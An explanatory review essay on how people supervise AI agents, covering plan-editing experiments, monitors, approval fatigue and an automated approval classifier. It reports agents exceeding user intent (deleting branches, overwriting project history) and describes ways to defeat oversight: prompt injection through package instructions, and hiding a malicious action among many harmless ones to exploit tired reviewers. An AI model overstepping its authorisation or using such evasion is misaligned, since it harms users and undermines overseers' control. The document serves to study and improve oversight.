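In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to stop people from abandoning a useful algorithm because it makes mistakes. Participants predicted real high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a statistical model, and the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

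In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. Three groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose them. This rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

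| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more. But their corrections can't explain much of the difference. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would only cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5, and nobody corrected the forecasts that well. The groups did better mainly because more of their members used the model.

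A third experiment, with 818 people, shows what the corrections were worth. In the first of two rounds, the researchers decided how each person would use the model. Those who could change its forecasts freely made significantly larger errors than those who had to accept them, so on average their changes did harm. They still came away with a better opinion of the model. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model's forecasts unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not. (The second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be, which may explain part of the difference.)

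These experiments are good evidence that control makes people more willing to use a model, but they do not show that it calibrates trust. The model was more accurate than most participants, so anything that made people rely on it more also made them more accurate, and nobody had to recognise a bad model. In a further experiment, some participants chose between their own forecasts and the model's, and others between their own and an earlier participant's. Letting them adjust the model's or other person's forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose the other person from 21% to 41%. Control therefore made both sources more acceptable by about the same amount. The researchers caution that people might still reject a much less accurate algorithm, but a company with a mediocre agent could probably win some users by adding a few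 settings.

### Editing plans and supervising actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both users' trust in an AI agent and how accurate that trust was. The results cover 248 people who worked online with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as buying currency or setting an alarm. All the actions were simulated, so no real money was spent.

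Participants each did six tasks in one of four groups. One group could edit the agent's plans, one supervised its actions, one did both, and one did neither. Editing meant adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Supervisors could accept each proposed action, give feedback on it, or specify a different one, and they could have the agent repeat a step if they disliked the result. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 supervisors intervened in at least one task.

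The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set weekday alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
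| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, but involvement clearly mattered in some tasks. The currency plan put both trades in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step. It always missed a trade unless someone split the step, which few people did even though the tutorial had covered this. In the Japan task the plan was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervisors could correct this, and more of them ended up with a suitable trip.

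Editing also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, it reduced success from about 92% to 79%, averaged over the groups with and without supervision. In the currency task, where the plan was flawed, it raised success from zero to about 12%. If all of an agent's plans resembled one of these two, letting users edit them would raise overall success only when more than about half were flawed. This estimate is rough because it rests on two tasks, but it suggests that routine editing becomes less useful as agents get better at planning.

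### Why a plausible plan misleads its reviewers

After each stage, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Every group averaged 50% or 51% on this measure. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who could not edit them and trusted every one would have scored exactly 50%.

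The group with no involvement trusted correct and flawed plans almost equally often, 87% and 86% of the time. Their trust was therefore almost no guide to whether a plan was correct. Half of all the plans were flawed, and so were about half of the plans they trusted. If they had still trusted 87% of the correct plans but only 30% of the flawed ones, about a quarter of the plans they trusted would have been flawed.

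The score is somewhat harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78% of cases without help, so many people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. This doesn't apply to the currency plan, which failed every time in the uninvolved group even though 89% of that group trusted it.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because they looked plausible. Every plan had a clear structure and covered most of the request, which is about all a reader can check quickly. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The currency plan mentioned both trades, but its text did not show how the agent would turn a step into an action, which is where the fault lay. He and colleagues propose displaying the predicted action beside each step, so that a user who had asked for two trades would see that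 the agent was going to make only one. They also suggest a trial run in simulation, so that the user could judge the results instead of the plan.

The paper's results show that people trusted plausible plans too much. Its abstract says that users can "easily mistrust" agents with such plans, which Dizon and colleagues took to mean that trust falls.

Participants judged finished results a little better than plans. After the researchers excluded tasks in which editing had made the plan worse, participants' trust was calibrated in about 65% of cases in all four groups. They would have scored between 50% and 58%, depending on the group, by trusting every result. Three groups did 12 to 14 percentage points better than that, but the group involved in both stages did only 7 points better. Taking part had improved some of the results without making people better at judging them. In the Japan task,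 roughly six in ten uninvolved participants trusted a wrong itinerary.

Involvement also had drawbacks. People were less confident about the stages they took part in, and those involved in both stages reported a heavier mental workload. Being less confident did not make people better calibrated, so it did not help them spot the failures. People who had used automatic assistants more tended to trust this one more, but their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated (a correlation of −0.20).

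The experiment may underestimate how well users would check plans that affect them. Participants earned £0.05 for each good plan or correct result and would never have to take the trip to Japan. The professor would look harder at an itinerary she had to follow, and she would know at once if a hotel was in the wrong city. Current agents also make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but their plans are at least as well written, so the remaining mistakes may be no easier to see.

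### Revising the plan while the work is under way

In He and colleagues' experiment, a supervisor who noticed that the agent had left out a trade could not go back and add a step. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system without this strict division between planning and execution. It places agents inside a document that a scientific researcher is working on. The researcher and the agent write a plan and carry out its steps together in the document, which shows the tasks, who does each one, and how far along they are.

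Planning and execution alternate in Cocoa. A researcher could, for example, let the agent search for papers, then read the results and change the remaining steps before the agent summarised the papers. She could also do one step herself and leave the next to the agent. This would have let someone in the currency task add the missing trade as soon as she noticed it was missing.

It should also help with plausible plans, since the user sees some results before committing to the rest. A list of irrelevant papers is easier to recognise as a mistake than a step such as "search for relevant papers". But she still has to read the list, and the agent has to show her what it left out, because the list might look fine even if the agent silently dropped every paper published before 2020.

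### Choices the agent did not report

Users can't review a choice they never see, so the usefulness of an agent's report depends on which choices it mentions. Sun and colleagues tested whether eight language models, acting as monitors with access to the underlying record, could find the choices that reports left out. One test used the 100 coding sessions that ended with a user's objection, and two others used software projects that the researchers had altered.

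In the first altered set, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 projects without making any existing tests fail. For example, a program that had scored answers by exact match might now accept answers with a similar meaning. The monitor received the original documentation and the altered code, and had to find the changes. In the other set, they left the code alone but deleted 484 requirements from the documentation of 100 projects. The monitor had to find the choices in the code that the documentation no longer specified.

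When the models had direct access to the projects, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for explaining how the behaviour had changed. In the real sessions, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence for the disputed decision in 34% to 55% of cases. Long records were harder, and the average for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

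Sun and colleagues also built a program that organises the record before the monitor reads it. The program links the user's requests to the agent's actions and replies, and keeps a pointer to each original passage. This raised the success rate in the real sessions for all eight models, but only to between 37% and 61%.

A monitor can also waste the user's attention by flagging harmless choices. The researchers therefore gave three models 50 real sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without one, and asked them to tell the two groups apart.

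| Monitor | Correct alerts, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Correct alerts, organised record | False alarms, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly every session, so its alerts were about as uninformative as the approvals in He and colleagues' study. It looks like the best monitor only if false alarms are ignored. GLM-5.3 with the organised record was much more selective. But if only one session in ten contained a decision worth disclosing, then in 1,000 sessions it would find 54 of the 100 decisions and raise 144 false alarms, so only about one alert in four would be correct.

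All 500 altered behaviours passed the existing tests although each contradicted the documentation, so finished work can run and still be wrong. The results also suggest that giving the user a complete log is not enough, because sessions in the longest third had a median length of about 86,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and few users will read that much after every job. The user has an advantage over a monitor because she knows what she wanted, and she may recognise a bad choice immediately once someone points it out.

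Sun and colleagues tried this in OpenAI's Codex by having it review its own work at set points and raise any important choice with the user. In one of five research tasks, the plan asked for the best configuration of a classifier without defining "best". One setting classified 70% of cases correctly and found every positive case. The other classified 80% correctly but found only a third of the positives. Without the review, Codex delivered the second setting without asking. With the review, it asked, and the user also chose the more accurate setting. The user's answer did not change the outcome, but it would have if the classifier had been screening patients for a serious disease.

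In another task, examples reserved for checking a model had leaked into its training data and made it appear to improve. The review found and disclosed the leak, and the original model was kept. These cases show how such a review could work, but they are little evidence of how often it would, because the researchers chose five known kinds of failure and ran each task only once with the review and once without it.

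### When review catches mistakes

Keeping a decision protects a user only in so far as she catches the agent's mistakes. The share she catches, r, depends on three things:

r = s × j × c

Here s is the chance she sees the choice, j is the chance she recognises it as wrong once she sees it, and c is the chance she can still correct it. Suppose the professor sees half of her agent's mistaken choices, recognises 80% of those, and can correct 90% of the ones she recognises. She catches 36% of its mistakes. Perfect judgement would raise that to only 45%, while having the agent show her every choice would raise it to 72%.

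In the Japan task, supervisors could see the itinerary, compare it with the request and have the agent choose again. Success rose from about 5% to 23%, though most supervisors still missed the problem. People in the currency task could not tell from the plan what the agent would do, and could not change the plan once it had begun. The students whose agent emailed a professor without showing them a preview saw what it had done only when it was too late to correct it.

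The people who adjusted forecasts could see and correct each one, but they had little basis for correcting them. They had the same nine facts about each student as the model, which made more accurate predictions from them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey note that larger adjustments may improve forecasts when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. The professor often has such information. If her agent has to free an hour on Thursday, it can identify the meetings that are easiest to move, but she knows that the student in one of them is thinking of dropping out. A plan to "reschedule a low-priority meeting" gives her no chance to use that knowledge. The agent should name the student and wait for the professor's answer before it writes to him.

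## Does approval still protect users after months of use?

An agent that names the student and waits for an answer protects the professor only if she reads the request. She will probably read the first one carefully. By the three-hundredth, she may approve it without looking, or she may have told the agent to stop asking. Most experiments on approval last minutes, so they can't show how users' habits change over months. Usage records from coding agents are more informative, because many developers have used these agents daily for months.

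### What changes with experience

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the interactions, so a Claude model classified them. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch on full auto-approval. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

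Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

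The longest turns grew too. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. The median stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the growth came from a tiny share of turns.

Claude's own questions also limited how long it worked alone. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

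### Is this growing trust?

Anthropic suggests that users steadily accumulate trust. That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations, several of which Anthropic mentions. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval, so part of the rise may come from people discovering auto-approval, which they would have preferred from the beginning. Others may have switched it on because they were tired of clicking, and their sessions look the same as those of people who trust the agent.

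The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who don't. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, 43% of the experienced users will auto-approve, although no one has come to trust the agent more. Such selection is likely because anyone in the sample with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The sample includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later.

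Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which take longer and need more correction. Among agents built by other companies, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, even if the user doesn't trust the agent any more than before.

Catching a mistake is only one reason users interrupt Claude. In about a third of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

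The best evidence that some of the trust was deserved comes from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December, its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If trust is calibrated, people should intervene less as the agent improves, as they did here. But Anthropic was studying its own product and employees, and its own model judged whether each task had succeeded.

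*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, found that users stopped Claude Code more often than it stopped itself, the opposite of what Anthropic found. The study collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who let a logging tool publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result.

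Baumann and colleagues also found that users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They mostly supervised the agent after it had finished. Checking afterward suits code, which a developer can revise before anyone uses it, but it would be too late for an email already sent to a student.

Frequent objections did not guarantee safe code either, since users who objected to nearly half of the agent's responses still saved code with new security weaknesses. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code a developer saved, automated checks found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code and 0.15 when people and the agent shared the work. The projects in these groups may have differed, so the agent may not be responsible for the whole gap.

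### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and gives approval fatigue as a reason for building an alternative. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has separately reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, which is certainly enough time to tire of the prompts.

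A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse 30 of them. A user who reads every request and judges perfectly approves 97%. So does a user who refuses 30 requests at random, but she catches only about one of the 30 bad ones. To tell these two users apart, a researcher has to know which requests were bad.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers refused only 13.6% of these commands, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

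The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers were already approving 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had little reason to be tired. More breaks might have brought the later rejection rate back up to 17%, which would still be very poor protection. Participants in Yan's experiment on permission rules also approved two in five unrequested actions after only a few minutes.

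Real developers may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. They also seem to pay more attention to some questions than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so this is not a fair test of attention, but it shows that users don't approve everything an agent presents.

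*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe, Maes and colleagues, 2026) found that people also miss mistakes because they run only general checks or misread the evidence of a fault. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes introduced a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes introduced one that the checks did not detect. Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they often missed the others while remaining highly confident.

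In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several people said they did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One recalled paying attention again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A permission prompt usually gives no such warning, because it looks the same for a dangerous command as for a routine one.

### When asking more makes things worse

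If attention runs out, each unnecessary request makes the user less likely to catch a dangerous action later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect. A program called a guard decides which of an agent's actions to send to a human reviewer and lets the rest go ahead. The chance that the reviewer judges a request correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is how many the reviewer can handle before tiring. The reviewer is perfect up to C, loses two percentage points with every further request, and never falls below 20%.

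Suppose C is 25 and an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the work. If the guard asks the reviewer about every action, the reviewer misses an average of 4.4 dangerous ones. A better guard might ask about only 30 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is still fresh for nearly all 30 and misses about 0.1 of the nine on average. The guard also lets one through without asking, so the total missed is about 1.1, a quarter as many as when the guard asks about everything.

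This works only if the guard can tell which actions are dangerous. If it picked its 30 at random, seven of the ten dangerous actions would never reach the reviewer. In this model, a guard that can't tell actions apart should always ask about everything, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, two-thirds of which needed approval or should not have gone ahead. Another language model scored the risk of the actions that simple rules could not settle. The table shows the share of requests at which the fewest dangerous actions got through.

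| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When a guard asked the user to approve 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When a guard asked for approval of 26%, the attack started to work only at about 100 harmless actions.

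These results come from a simulated reviewer, not from people. Turan chose the shape of the reviewer's fatigue curve, and the result that too many requests do harm follows from that choice. The reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, so the model fits one long session better than months of use, when people rest but also form habits.

The results from Anthropic's testers support the assumption that people get worse at reviewing, but not that they start out perfect. If the reviewer in the example caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, they would catch about 1.1 of the ten when asked about everything, and about 1.5 when asked only the better guard's 30 requests. Asking less is still better, but neither policy would protect the user much.

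### Letting another model approve

In Claude Code's auto mode, software handles most approvals. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. Actions that could do more damage, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, go to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks them.

The classifier compares each action with what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to clean up some branches (separate lines of work on a program) doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. A rule about spending or deleting can't make this comparison. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards approval, or the web pages and files the agent has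 read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions and releases those that seem harmless. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Error | Cases tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
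| Allowed a real action that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an invented attempt to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overreach, although with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but counted weak evidence of consent as enough. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

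When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These rules make false alarms less disruptive and bring in a person when the agent keeps trying actions that get blocked.

Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it against them. When Apollo tested it again, including with attacks Anthropic had not seen, the classifier's miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had faced.

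Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only the few actions that the classifier was unsure about. The commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier because someone had inserted them into unrelated work, and an agent that oversteps while trying to help is harder to catch.

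Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the systems may flag one kind of session more often than the other.

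Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection attacks, which rely on hidden instructions. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models resisted nearly every attack by themselves, the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds. The effect of automated review is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

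Even after a perfect score on 72 scenarios, attacks could still work at least some of the time in as many as 4% of new scenarios, if the 72 were a random sample of all such attacks. Real attackers can also adapt to the defence, whereas Trajectory Labs had tuned these attacks against an older Claude model.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison responded to these claims the day after Anthropic published them, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a particular tool before running the package's tests. The tool secretly steals data, but the command would look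 like an ordinary part of the task, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

Willison would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm. This protection doesn't depend on the judgement of a tired user or a classifier at the moment of approval, but it limits what the agent can do. Without access to her students' records, the professor's agent can't leak them or answer a question about a student's grade.

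For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode was little or no review. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything through. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, so it restores some protection for the users who wrote them.

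In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The new default makes future usage records harder to interpret, because a new user whose agent works without asking may never have changed the setting.

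### How developers say they supervise

Logs show what users approve but not why. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This habit is risky because an agent can read a password file or delete a database and still produce a flawless program, so reviewing the code would not reveal the harm.

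Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who were not, so awareness did not seem to make people more careful. The survey can't show why. People who approve freely may learn about the problems by running into them, or the heaviest users may both know more and check less.

How much freedom developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the kind of work, which we wouldn't expect if their trust were well calibrated. But some of this variation may be sensible, because developers also differ in their projects, their agents and how serious a mistake would be for them. The results are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, excluding most of the others because people had answered too quickly.

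Most of these developers said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. When asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, they wanted more than reliability. In over half of the answers, they asked for agents that have firm limits, show what they are doing or make their actions reversible.

People also supervise at different points in the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and found that they supervised agents in four ways: they set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Approval prompts are a small part of this supervision. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found much the same mixture in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. How closely people checked depended on the importance of the task, the possible consequences, their trust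 in the agent and the time they had.

People take shortcuts in every form of supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how developers in Dhanorkar's study assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code that passed its tests was correct. These assumptions save a lot of time and are usually right, but they fail when faults are silent, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where incorrect code passed its tests.

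Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue. An agent that learns from approvals would then learn preferences the user doesn't have. The researchers also recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the professor refuses to cancel on one student, an agent that can't tell which kind of refusal this is may propose cancelling on another.

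### Should the law require approval?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules to prescribe how people must supervise agents. It says that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules about whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters.

The experiment with paid testers supports the narrow version of this argument. A law requiring people to approve every command would often create a record of approvals but protect users very little. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because people can hand more work to an agent that rarely stops for approval. It reports that auto mode users on business plans complete about 25% more code changes. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside evidence.

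Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, reach a different conclusion from many of the same facts. They agree that approving a long stream of prompts exhausts people, but they think the more basic problem is that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills and awareness they need to supervise it. As an agent improves, its user gets less practice at dealing with mistakes before a serious one happens.

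The same objection applies to Anthropic's alternative, in which a person watches an agent and intervenes when necessary. She has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time, and a stop button won't help much if months of smooth operation have dulled her attention. Experienced users interrupt more often, which shows that they are still active, but nobody has shown that they interrupt the turns that would have caused harm.

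Mitchell and colleagues want agents to stop for explicit verification before consequential steps, rather than before every action, and to present related changes together so that the user can judge them as a whole. For important decisions, the user might record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work to check whether the reviewer catches them.

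These measures have drawbacks. Planted errors and timing records are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could use them to judge staff. People may also dislike systems that make them think harder. The proposals draw on decades of research into automation, but little of it tested people supervising language-model agents.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often faster than she can follow. They argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and tired people don't read them. Developers may also use approvals to train future agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training could reward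 agents for sounding confident.

Both positions are compatible with requiring approval for only a few serious actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Requiring approval for those alone would mean about eight requests per 1,000 actions. An office agent that mostly sends messages would have to ask far more often, and someone would have to identify irreversible actions reliably. But fatigue would be much less of a problem than if users had to approve every command.

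Asking users less often would not be enough, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The form of the request probably matters too. Under a consultation rule like Myers and Morley's, the professor would choose which of three meetings to give up, instead of approving a cancellation her agent had picked. She could still take the first one without reading the others. An employer or developer could measure how often people do that by occasionally including an option that nobody should choose.
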